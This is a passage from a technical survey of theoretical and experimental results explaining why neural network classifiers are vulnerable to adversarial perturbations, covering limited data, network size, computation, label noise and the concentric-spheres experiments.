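A large gradient alone does not prove that the label flips, because neurons may switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perpendicular perturbation that provably flips it. Its direction is the same for every input up to sign, and its length is at most

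8√2·|N(x)|·(m/b)·√(d/s),

where N(x) is the network's output and b is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current label. Their proof needs s to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d). With the 784 coordinates of an MNIST image, that allows no more than three neurons, so the theorem says little about networks of ordinary width at that size. They regard this requirement as a limitation of the proof technique.

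Separation within the subspace does not remove this weakness. Consider a linear classifier f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with a positive example at (5, 0) and a negative one at (−5, 0). Training changes w₁ but leaves w₂ at its initial value, say 1. If training stops when the outputs are 5 and −5, then w₁ = 1, and a vertical move of just over 5 flips either label. If the examples are instead at (50, 0) and (−50, 0), they are ten times as far apart, but w₁ = 0.1 gives the same outputs, and the same vertical move still flips either label. A wider gap helps against vertical moves only if it also leads to larger outputs.

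Ambiguous data cannot explain these perturbations, because a perpendicular move takes an input further from every possible input of both classes.

In the same example, starting w₂ at 0.1 instead of 1 increases the vertical distance to 50. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights have a similar effect in their networks. Reducing the initial standard deviation from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2), a factor of about 40 for 784 coordinates, keeps the perpendicular gradient below 1/√d. This suggests that flipping an output of constant size would take a change of order √d.

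ℓ2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, achieves the same reduction during training. Each step multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, shrinking them by a factor of 40 takes about 37,000 steps. Both theorems bound the gradient at the input, not the distance to the decision boundary.

An experiment by Melamed and colleagues supports this effect on distance. They reduced MNIST images to a 32-dimensional subspace of the original 784-dimensional space and trained a three-layer network on them. When the first layer's initial weights were smaller, attacks perpendicular to the subspace had to be longer to succeed, as did attacks in unrestricted directions. The length needed for attacks within the subspace hardly changed.

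Small initial weights are only a partial remedy, because the feature-averaging theorem assumes them and its networks are still fragile along the class centres. Real images also lie near such a subspace but not exactly in it (153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST), so training would slowly change some of the weights that the subspace theorem treats as fixed.

### A different activation

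Min and Vidal showed in 2024 that training on clustered data can produce a robust classifier rather than a fragile one if the ReLU is replaced with a polynomial ReLU, which is based on a power of the ReLU's output. Neurons then tend to learn the directions of individual clusters. The trained classifier is accurate and withstands attacks of constant size when the cluster centres have length 1, which corresponds to attacks of order √d when the centres have length √d.

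A cubed ReLU shows why. Suppose the centres are orthogonal and have length 1, half of the 1,600 clusters are positive, and the network has one neuron without a bias for each centre. Moving a positive centre by 0.5 against the averaged direction u gives it an overlap of 0.0125 with each of the 800 negative centres. With ordinary ReLU neurons, these overlaps add up to 10, far more than the correct neuron's output of about 1. With cubed ReLU neurons, each overlap contributes about 0.000002, for a total of 0.0016. The correct neuron contributes 0.96, so the label does not change.

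The power also affects what the neurons learn. The slope of a cubed ReLU is 3t² at a positive value t, so training examples that already overlap strongly with a neuron change its weights the most. A slightly larger initial overlap with one cluster can therefore grow. An ordinary ReLU has the same slope for all examples that activate the neuron, which favours averaging over them.

Min and Vidal (2025) later proved a stronger result in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) is a distribution made of normally distributed clusters, and "orthonormal" means that the cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1. Two such centres are √2 apart, so an attack of size about 0.71 can shift two clusters from opposite classes towards each other until they coincide. Min and Vidal determined the largest attack that any classifier can withstand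 on this data while remaining accurate. They also proved that gradient flow on a polynomial ReLU network with one hidden layer finds a classifier that reaches this limit without adversarial training.

ReLU networks become fragile on the same type of data, so the clusters alone cannot cause the fragility. Min and Vidal also found that polynomial activations made small networks much more robust on real datasets. These results do not explain the behaviour of deep image classifiers, most of which use other activations.

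### How long training takes to reach a robust limit

A robust limit is useful only if training gets close to it in a reasonable number of steps. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied this for about the simplest possible ReLU network. It has one input, two hidden neurons and two training examples, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at 1:

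f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The half-gap is 1, and the most robust boundary is at 0. Once the network classifies both examples with low enough loss, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with this boundary. Gradient descent with a small fixed step size has the same limit, but for almost every initialization the boundary's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

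Once each neuron responds to only one of the examples, the boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and biases, while the denominator grows logarithmically with the number of training steps. If the constant is 1, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the best position requires a denominator of about 100, which takes more than 10^40 steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

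Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 trials with a common random initialization, and training reached a low loss in 2,368 of them. By their formula, the constant is at least 1 in about 10% of successful runs, and the simulations matched this. The researchers argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but the theorem does not cover such networks.

Slow convergence does not make this network fragile, however. The theorem rules out quick convergence to the best margin but still allows quick convergence to a good one. Suppose that w₁ starts at 2.85, w₂ at −0.25 and both biases at 0, with a learning rate of 0.3. The boundary starts at 0, moves to about 0.21 after 100 steps and returns to about 0.09 after a million. Even at its worst, it is 0.79 from the nearer example, or 79% of the half-gap.

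### Which assumptions change the outcome

The number of clusters per class matters as much as the activation. With a single orthogonal cluster in each class, k is 2, and the feature-averaging network's boundary is √(d/2) from each centre. That is half the distance between the centres, so averaging does not reduce robustness.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) also proves that training can reduce each class to one direction. The theorem assumes that inputs have positive inner products within a class and negative ones between classes, and that the ReLU network starts from small weights. The hidden-layer outputs for each class then end up on a single line. The theorem does not address robustness. However, the case of two clusters shows that using one direction per class is not harmful in itself, though it becomes harmful when a class contains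 many unrelated clusters.

ReLU networks trained on many clusters are fragile both after finitely many steps and in the limit, so stopping within the period covered by the proof doesn't make them robust. On the two points, training time affects only how soon the classifier reaches the best margin.

The table gives the effect of each change. Lengths assume cluster centres of length √d, and the classes have similar numbers of clusters.

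| Assumption | Original setting and outcome | Changed setting and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU on many clusters: changes of order √(d/k) flip labels | Polynomial ReLU: robust to changes of order √d |
| Cluster geometry | Many orthogonal clusters per class, averaged by a ReLU network: boundary √(d/k) from the centres | One cluster per class: boundary √(d/2) from the centres, the best possible |
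| Labels | Class labels: changes of order √(d/k) flip labels | Cluster labels and separate neurons for each cluster: robust to changes of order √d |
| Initial weights perpendicular to the data | Standard size: large perpendicular gradients and short perturbations | Small initial weights or enough ℓ2 regularization: perpendicular gradient at most 1/√d |
| Training time, two points on a line | Gradient flow in the limit: margin equal to the half-gap | Gradient descent for t steps: margin short of the half-gap by order 1/ln t |

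## Proofs from limited data, network size, computation and noisy labels

In most of the preceding proofs, the network could have been robust, but gradient training led it to a fragile solution. A learner can also fail to learn a robust classifier because it has too few examples, too small a network, too little computing time or wrong labels in its training set. Theorists have proved results about each obstacle on data where a robust classifier exists.

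### Too few examples near the boundary

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) ask how many examples it takes to learn a robust linear classifier. They assume that some flat boundary has zero robust error at the attack radius ε, a stronger condition than a gap of 2ε between the classes. Their results hold in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

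Let ρ be the ℓ2 diameter of such data divided by its linear margin. A classical theorem shows that the maximum-margin linear classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, has expected ordinary error at most of order ρ²/n after n examples, whatever the dimension d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not extend to robust error. For any method of learning a linear classifier, there are distributions with a constant ρ on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. Ten times as many coordinates can therefore require ten times as many examples for the same robust error, while the bound on ordinary error stays the same.

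The hard distributions consist of d parallel line segments, each with a gap near its middle. Inputs below the gap are labelled −1 and inputs above it +1. In ℓ2, each segment is 4.5ε long and the gap is about 2ε long, so the classes are only just far enough apart for zero robust error to be possible. The centres of the gaps vary slightly from one segment to the next, and the only linear classifier with zero robust error is the hyperplane through all d centres.

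An accurate boundary only has to cross each missing stretch at some point. Because the segments are parallel and their missing stretches are at similar heights, a learner can tell roughly where to put the boundary from examples on a few segments. A robust boundary must pass through the centre of every missing stretch, and a learner can locate a centre precisely only from examples near the ends of its stretch. When n is large, each segment has about n/d examples, so the nearest example is typically a distance of order d/n of the segment's length from the end of the stretch. A boundary that is off by that much leaves a similar fraction of inputs within reach of an attack. The formal proof draws the centres at random and averages over all the distributions that could have produced a given sample. The learned classifier depends only on the sample, so it cannot suit all of those distributions.

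Earlier lower bounds used two overlapping normal distributions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that robust learning needed d times as much data in that setting only if the best possible robust error was about d times the best possible ordinary error. Both errors are zero in their own construction, so a difference between them cannot explain why robust learning needs more data there.

Robust learning no longer needs extra training examples when the gap between the classes is much wider than the attack size ε. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this with a version of the perceptron, an algorithm for linear classification. It starts with the weight vector w = 0 and goes through the examples once. For each example, it finds the worst change to the input within ε. If the changed input z is on the wrong side of the boundary, it adds y·z to w, where y is the correct label.

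Let γ be the linear margin that remains when an adversary may move every input by ε. Suppose that no attacked input is longer than D, and that the best boundary passes through the origin and is perpendicular to a vector v of length 1. Each update then increases w·v by at least γ. It also increases ‖w‖² by at most D², because z was on the wrong side. After M updates,

Mγ ≤ w·v ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ D√M,

so M is at most (D/γ)². At most (D/γ)² of the n examples cause a robust error during training, which is an average rate of (D/γ)²/n. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for the final classifier, with D as the diameter of the attacked data. Neither bound contains d.

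The table gives this ratio for data with an ℓ2 diameter of 10 and a linear margin of 1.

| ℓ2 attack radius ε | Diameter D under attack | Remaining margin γ | (D/γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 0.9 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.5 | 484 |
| 0.99 | 11.98 | 0.01 | 1.4 million |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | no bound |

Requiring robustness at a radius of a tenth of the margin raises the bound by only 28%. The hard distributions correspond to the last row, where no margin remains. So if a linear classifier is trained against attacks, a shortage of data does not explain fragility well at radii far below the margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the fast rate to kernel classifiers, which are linear after a fixed transformation of the input, but leave open whether the lower bound also extends to them.

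### Networks too small for a robust boundary

A network might also have too few parameters to represent a robust boundary. Li and colleagues show that this is not a serious obstacle on the training set. Given n training examples in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, some ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, is robust on all of them at any radius below half of the half-gap. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, nd is about 154 million. They prove a lower bound of only order √(nd), or about 12,400, so the number of parameters that robust fitting needs is unknown.

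Robustness on new inputs can require far more parameters. The proof uses the VC dimension, which for ReLU networks with p parameters is at most of order p², up to a logarithmic factor. A network that can label G points in every possible way has a VC dimension of at least G, so it needs at least roughly √G parameters.

Separation alone allows so many labellings that even ordinary classification, with no adversary, can require a very large network. A grid of points in the unit cube with spacing 2r has about (1/(2r))^d points, and under any labelling the classes are at least 2r apart. Some labelling therefore requires a network with about (1/(2r))^(d/2) parameters, ignoring smaller factors. For r = 0.05 and d = 784, that is 10^392. Since networks of practical size classify images accurately, real data must have more structure than separation. Li and colleagues therefore also assume that a flat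 boundary classifies everything correctly.

The proof uses the grid described earlier, which has G = K^(d−1) points, with K about 1/(2r), and a tiny offset that reveals each label. An attack can cancel the offset, so a robust network must give the right label at height 1/2, whatever the pattern of labels. Suppose networks with p parameters could do this for every pattern. A single larger network with about p³ parameters could then imitate all of them by changing its weights. It could therefore label the G points in every possible way, so its VC dimension would be at least G. That dimension is at most of order p⁶, so p must be at least about K^((d−1)/6). This is about 10^130 for r = 0.05 and d = 784, but only about 32 in ten dimensions with the same r, so the bound is a serious obstacle only in high dimension.

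The exponential growth remains even if some errors are allowed. A network that is wrong on at most 10% of the grid still gets many half-sized subsets of the grid entirely right. Li and colleagues count these subsets over all patterns and conclude that some half of the grid receives at least 1.26^G different labellings, so the VC dimension must be at least 0.05G. The robust error of any smaller network is therefore above a positive constant for some pattern, as long as no part of the grid has much less than its even share of the probability. The result holds at any fixed fraction of the half-gap because the offset can be made even smaller.

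If the flat boundary in this example had a linear margin above ε, as in the data of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it would be robust with only d + 1 parameters. The grid example also has too little data as well as too few parameters. If the labels are random, a sample contains no information that would survive the attack about grid points outside the sample, so a classifier of any size fails on at least about half of those points. A larger network would help only with exponentially many examples.

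Many researchers believe that images lie near a manifold, a smooth surface of dimension k much smaller than d. For such data, Li and colleagues prove that a network can achieve zero robust error with a number of parameters exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. Their network approximates the distance-based function f, which is 1 or −1 on the data and changes by at most c under an attack of size c·r. A network that stays within 1 − c of f therefore keeps the correct sign under such an attack. Approximating f takes far fewer parameters on a k-dimensional surface than in the whole cube.

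This guarantee covers only attacks that stay on the manifold. It excludes perpendicular changes like those that fooled the networks of Melamed and colleagues.

In the worst case, the number of parameters must also grow exponentially with k. For separation in ℓ∞, the lower bound is of order (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2). Li and colleagues cite evidence that MNIST digits vary in about ten ways. With k = 10 and d = 784, the formula gives fewer than two parameters at r = 0.05 and about 5,700 at r = 0.01, ignoring an unspecified constant. The exponential bound therefore does not rule out small robust networks for data like MNIST.

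### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if a function with p parameters fits n training examples of dimension d more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. With n and d as in CIFAR-10 and p = 1.5 million, √(nd/p) is about 10. Reducing it to 1 takes about nd parameters, or 154 million. Fitting the data at all takes only about n parameters, so a smooth fit takes about d times as many.

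The law concerns the steepest slope of a function. A function can be steep in a few places and still be robust at most inputs, so the law does not give a lower bound on robust error. Li and colleagues make this distinction when comparing the law with their own theorem.

Bubeck and Sellke assume that the weights are not exponentially large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. Such a function can barely fit random errors in the labels. Ignoring constants, a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n such errors with probability about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit the errors only if p is at least about nd/L².

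The factor d comes from isoperimetry. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that, for functions with moderate Lipschitz constants in high dimension, isoperimetry gives faster decay than Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of bounded quantities. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general distributions.

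Two widely separated classes do not satisfy isoperimetry together, because the smooth function f is 1 on one class and −1 on the other, far from its average on both. The law also covers mixtures, so it is enough for each class to satisfy isoperimetry on its own. But the law still requires label noise, so it gives no lower bound when every input has one correct label and the training labels are all correct.

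### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists four possible explanations for fragility: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. It gives evidence against the data explanation and proves that the computational one is possible.

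Suppose the learner has F candidate classifiers, at least one of which has zero robust error. It can choose any candidate that makes no robust errors on the training set. A candidate with robust error above δ passes this check on n examples with probability at most (1 − δ)^n, so about ln(F)/δ examples are enough to eliminate all such candidates. With 2^d candidates and δ = 1%, this is about 70d examples.

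The number of examples is modest, but checking 2^d candidates one by one takes exponential time. The argument also requires that the list of candidates not be too long. For the grid of Li and colleagues, the list has a candidate for every pattern of labels, so ln(F) is exponential in d. Bubeck and colleagues extend the argument to classes whose inputs a neural network could generate from random noise. The number of examples then grows roughly with the network's number of weights times its number of layers.

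*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* shows that computation can be the obstacle, using a construction that hides a wide gap in directions the learner cannot find. The first version of the paper (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives the details. The construction starts from two distributions on a line that rarely produce nearby values but share their first few moments (the averages of the value, its square, its cube and so on). For example, let A be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let B be 0 with probability 2/3 and −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and average cube 0, like a standard normal variable, yet every value of A is at least 0.73 from every value of B. Distributions with more values can match more moments, but their values lie closer together.

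The full construction uses a set of hidden, perpendicular directions chosen at random. Along each hidden direction, one class follows A and the other follows B, while along all other directions both classes follow the same normal distribution. The distance between the classes grows with the square root of the number of hidden directions, so with 100 of them the classes are at least 7.3 apart in ℓ2. The actual construction adds a little normal noise to A and B, so the supports overlap, but the classes are well separated except with very small probability.

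The hardness proof covers statistical-query algorithms. These algorithms query the average of a function over each class and receive an answer within a chosen precision, rather than using individual examples. Common methods such as logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent fit this description. Because the moments match, a query can distinguish the classes only if it is sensitive to the hidden directions. There are exponentially many possible sets of hidden directions, all nearly perpendicular to one another, and each query can detect only a tiny fraction of these sets. Finding the right set therefore takes exponentially many queries, even with exponentially precise answers.

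This task is hard even without an adversary. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small positive number for the other. A linear classifier using this coordinate is perfectly accurate, but an attack larger than that number can erase the difference, leaving only the hidden directions to separate the classes. A robust classifier still exists and withstands ℓ2 changes of order (log d)^0.49, while inputs have length of order √d. For d = 150,528, these are about 3.4 and 388, ignoring constants.

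*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a second construction, which allows much more robustness and rules out robust learning by any efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The two classes are random bit strings and the outputs of a pseudo-random generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one.

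The classes are far apart because the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. With seeds of 5,000 bits and strings of 10,000 bits, it can produce at most 2^5,000 of the 2^10,000 possible strings. Nearly all random strings differ from every output in more than 1,000 positions, which is an ℓ2 distance above 31. The largest possible distance between two strings is 100.

With an ordinary generator, a robust classifier exists but no efficient program can compute it. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use a generator with a secret key, a pair of large prime numbers. A program that contains the key can classify efficiently, and the number of examples needed to identify the key is proportional to its length. But no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to classify much better than chance, assuming that it is hard to recognise squares modulo the product of two unknown primes.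 As before, an extra coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy without making robust learning easier.

### Wrong labels in the training set

Large networks can fit training sets with many wrong labels and still be accurate on new inputs. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* that fitting those labels can still make a classifier fragile. In their setting, each training label is wrong with probability η, and robust error compares the classifier's output with the correct label.

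The two vertical segments from earlier, which are 1 apart, show how this happens. If the training set has 1,000 examples and η is 5%, each segment has about 25 wrong labels. A mislabelled example typically lies about 0.002 from correctly labelled neighbours on the same segment. The gap between differently labelled examples in the sample is therefore close to zero, although the true classes are still 1 apart.

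A classifier that fits every training label must be wrong at about 50 points. It could be right everywhere else and so have zero ordinary error. But about 99% of inputs lie within 0.1 of a mislabelled example on their own segment, and an adversary can move them there. Every classifier that fits the sample therefore has a robust error of about 99% or more at a radius of 0.1, a fifth of the half-gap. The middle line is still perfectly robust, but it doesn't fit the wrong labels.

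The general theorem uses the covering number N, the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover the support. If

n ≥ (8N/η)·ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has robust error of at least 1/4 at radius ε. The theorem holds for any training method and any distribution with bounded support.

Two points in the same ball are at most ε apart, so a mislabelled example makes every input of the same true class in its ball vulnerable. Some balls may have too little probability to receive any examples, but Paleka and Sanyal show that enough of the distribution lies in balls with a probability of order 1/N or more. When n is as large as the theorem requires, each of these balls very likely contains a mislabelled example. For the two segments at ε = 0.1, N is 20, and the formula requires about 26,500 examples for δ = 1%. The direct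 calculation gave a much higher robust error with only 1,000 examples, so the bound is conservative even in a simple case.

This guarantee becomes impractical in high dimension because, like the guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers, it needs enough examples to cover the cube of possible MNIST images. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that number at roughly 10^784 for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. Fewer examples are enough if part of the data is tightly clustered. For instance, if 20% of inputs lie in a single ball, on the order of 1/η examples guarantee a robust error of 5%.

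No general theorem could require many fewer examples. Paleka and Sanyal show that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples with a robust error close to zero. When d is 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that hardly any clean input lies near a mislabelled one, so the classifier can fit the wrong labels by making errors only at the mislabelled points.

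Trained networks nevertheless become fragile with far fewer mislabeled examples. In earlier experiments that Paleka and Sanyal discuss, wrong labels greatly increased the robust error of networks trained on 50,000 MNIST images. Paleka and Sanyal also tested whether the data's low dimension could explain this. On CIFAR-10, networks reached a robust error of 80% with 10% wrong labels at a radius of 0.004, or with 70% wrong labels at a radius of 0.001. Under the theorem's scaling, the images would then have to vary in fewer than two dimensions, which is implausible.

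The way a network fits a wrong label may explain the difference. Paleka and Sanyal give an example with data on a horizontal line in the plane. One classifier errs only on a tiny interval around each wrong label, so few inputs are near an error. Another also errs only on a tiny interval of the line, but its region of wrong answers widens just above the line, like the top of a T. Short upward moves then cause errors over a long stretch of inputs, and on the order of 1/η examples are enough to make a constant fraction of inputs vulnerable.

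The kind of noise also matters. Uniformly random label errors are nearly as harmful as errors that an adversary places, since with twice the attack radius and a logarithmic factor more data they guarantee at least half as much robust error. Human errors are less harmful. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit human annotators' labels for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. About 9% and 40% of these labels, respectively, were wrong. In both cases the networks were more robust than networks trained with the same rate of random errors, and on CIFAR-10 they were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled tended to be unusual, so fewer ordinary images lie near them. Standard datasets also contain label errors, but these results suggest that the rate of human error is a poor guide to how much fragility it causes.

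### Worst cases and natural data

The lower bounds on data, network size and computation all rely on distributions that researchers designed to be difficult. Photographs may be nothing like a grid with arbitrary labels or the output of a cryptographic generator. The researchers acknowledge this objection and answer it in different ways.

Bubeck and colleagues call hardness on natural distributions the most important open question for their explanation, and add that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images. They do argue that their first construction is hard for more than statistical-query algorithms, which strengthens the case that the task is hard but doesn't make it more similar to photographs. For example, nearest-neighbour classifiers are not statistical-query algorithms, but they expect these classifiers to need exponentially many examples too, because the distances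 from an input to the two classes have nearly the same distribution.

Li and colleagues warn against applying their result for separation alone to real datasets. They add structure to the data and show that exponentially large networks can still be necessary when the classes are linearly separable or lie on a manifold. They conjecture that limited network size, rather than poor algorithms, causes the drop in robust accuracy between training and test images. But their added assumptions still allow labels to change arbitrarily from one grid point to the next. Photographs of the same object usually form larger groups with one label, and a robust boundary around a modest number of such groups can be simple. For example, the robust network for Gaussian clusters needed only one neuron per cluster.

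Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the dependence on the distribution as part of their result. They recommend that work on how much data robust learning needs take separation into account, because the same learning problem can require much more data when the attack reaches the margin than when it does not.

The theorem on noisy labels also applies to natural distributions, but it requires an enormous sample. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the theorem allows too many kinds of classifier, including ones that isolate each wrong label in a way that trained networks do not. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, a number of noisy examples polynomial in the dimension and the number of neurons is enough to force a constant robust error on some distribution in the unit cube.

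## Experiments that set the separation or the dimension by hand

With artificial data, researchers choose the distribution, so they can calculate the gap between classes exactly and tell which label is correct even for an input that an attack has altered. They can therefore rule out ambiguous inputs as the cause of a classifier's mistakes, which they can't do with photographs because nobody knows the true gap between the classes. They can also change the dimension of artificial data while keeping the rest of the task the same. A rough equivalent for photographs is to shrink them.

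### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a random point was drawn from. The radii are 1 and 1.3, so the half-gap is 0.15. A classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors and withstands every ℓ2 change shorter than 0.15.

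In 500 dimensions, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points. They then attacked the network by moving a point in small steps that increased the loss, rescaling the point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its correct label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

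A distance of 0.18 is longer than the half-gap of 0.15, so it does not by itself make the network fragile in the usual sense. An adversary who may leave the sphere can fool even the best classifier by moving a point just over 0.15 outwards. But the best classifier makes no errors on the spheres themselves, whereas this network makes errors there near typical points, even though none appeared in 20 million random tests.

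Flat slices through the centre show how this can happen. The network's boundary is close to the ideal circle on a slice in random directions, but on a slice through two errors that the attack found, the network classifies the whole outer circle as part of the inner sphere. Slices of the second kind occupy almost none of the 500-dimensional space.

*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) discusses another set of errors, which Nagarajan and Kolter had observed. Moving a training point straight to the other sphere changes its correct label, but a trained network misclassifies every training point moved this way. Each moved point on its own is distributed like a fresh random input, which the network classifies accurately. The network therefore responds too little to length near its training examples, even though length alone determines the correct label.

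Dimension had a large effect. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors below 100, though it may have missed some. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 in 500 dimensions.

### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier that mislabels a small share e of the inner sphere must have errors close to most of it. For a given e, the set of errors that is farthest from a random point on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In high dimension, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. A cap with share e therefore starts at a height of z/√d, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability e. A typical point has a height near 0, so it has to move about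 that far:

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about z/√d.

For an error rate e of 1%, z is 2.33, and the limit in 500 dimensions is 0.104. Doubling the limit to 0.208 requires reducing the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks in 500 dimensions to see how close real networks come to this limit. They used three architectures, the largest a ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The training sets had 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to estimate from a million random points, the measured distance was close to the limit.

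That comparison does not include more accurate networks, but the first network allows a rough check. It made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is very probably below 3 in 10 million, which puts the limit at 0.22 or more. The measured distance is 0.18, about a fifth shorter, and an attack can only overestimate the true distance. The network's errors are therefore somewhat closer to typical points than the geometry requires.

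The bound does not depend on the radius of the outer sphere. With a radius of 10 instead of 1.3, half the gap between the spheres would be 4.5, but if a classifier mislabelled 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error would still be at most 0.104. Concentration of measure explains why rare errors are close to most inputs, but not why a trained network makes any errors on a task with a perfect solution.

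### How wrong coefficients give right answers

Gilmer and colleagues studied the source of the errors with a simpler network, which squares the output of each hidden neuron, adds the squares and compares the total with a threshold. After a rotation of the coordinates, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The network classifies every point correctly exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When it was trained on 50 million points, all its coefficients fell in this range. When it was trained on a fixed set of one million, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range (the paper gives both 325 and 394).

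Errors in the coefficients can cancel out on random inputs. Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.4 and the other half 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its total is about 0.8, which is below 1. For a point on the outer sphere, the total is about 1.35. Fewer than one random input in a trillion gets the wrong label. But an adversary can push an inner point's total above 1 by moving it only about 0.26 along the sphere, to raise the second group's share of its squared length from a half to just over three quarters.

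Training did not correct bad coefficients, and it could even make good ones bad. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution, further training reduced the average loss, but after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. The loss is an average over random inputs, which almost never reveal a bad coefficient.

In 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that ignores 62% of the coordinates can still have an estimated error rate of about 1 in 100 trillion. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how to make such a classifier misclassify a point without moving it off the outer sphere. The attack shrinks the coordinates that the classifier uses until it labels the point "inner", then enlarges the ignored ones to restore the point's original length.

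### Learning from distances

Other methods do better on the spheres by using information that an ordinary network does not receive. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, start with a graph that joins two data points if they are at most T apart. They then give each point numbers, called spectral features, that vary across the dataset but differ as little as possible between joined points. These features come from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are joined. To classify a new input, they add it to the graph and apply a simple classifier to its features.

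Distances between random points in high dimension are very predictable. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 (√2) apart, two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other. With T = 1.49, the graph joins all the inner points to one another and leaves each outer point isolated. Moving a new input by ε changes its distance to any other point by at most ε, so a small attack cannot change this pattern.

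Garg and colleagues prove that the features then have one value on the inner sphere and another on the outer sphere, even under attack, except on a fraction of each sphere that shrinks exponentially with d. The proof covers attacks of up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres, which is 0.0375 here. They did not test the method on the spheres experimentally.

The same distances also cause the nearest-neighbour classifier to fail. An outer point is usually closer to the inner training examples, at 1.64, than to the outer ones, at 1.84, so the classifier mislabels it. The earlier guarantee for nearest neighbours requires a training example close to every input, which no feasible sample provides in 500 dimensions.

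The spectral method works because the distance from an input x to a random inner point is close to √(‖x‖² + 1), so each distance nearly determines ‖x‖. The threshold T also depends on the inner radius, which an ordinary network would have to learn from labels.

Garg and colleagues also tested spectral features on MNIST, but only on images altered to fool a different network. They warn that a stronger attack might do better, so the result is weak evidence of robustness.

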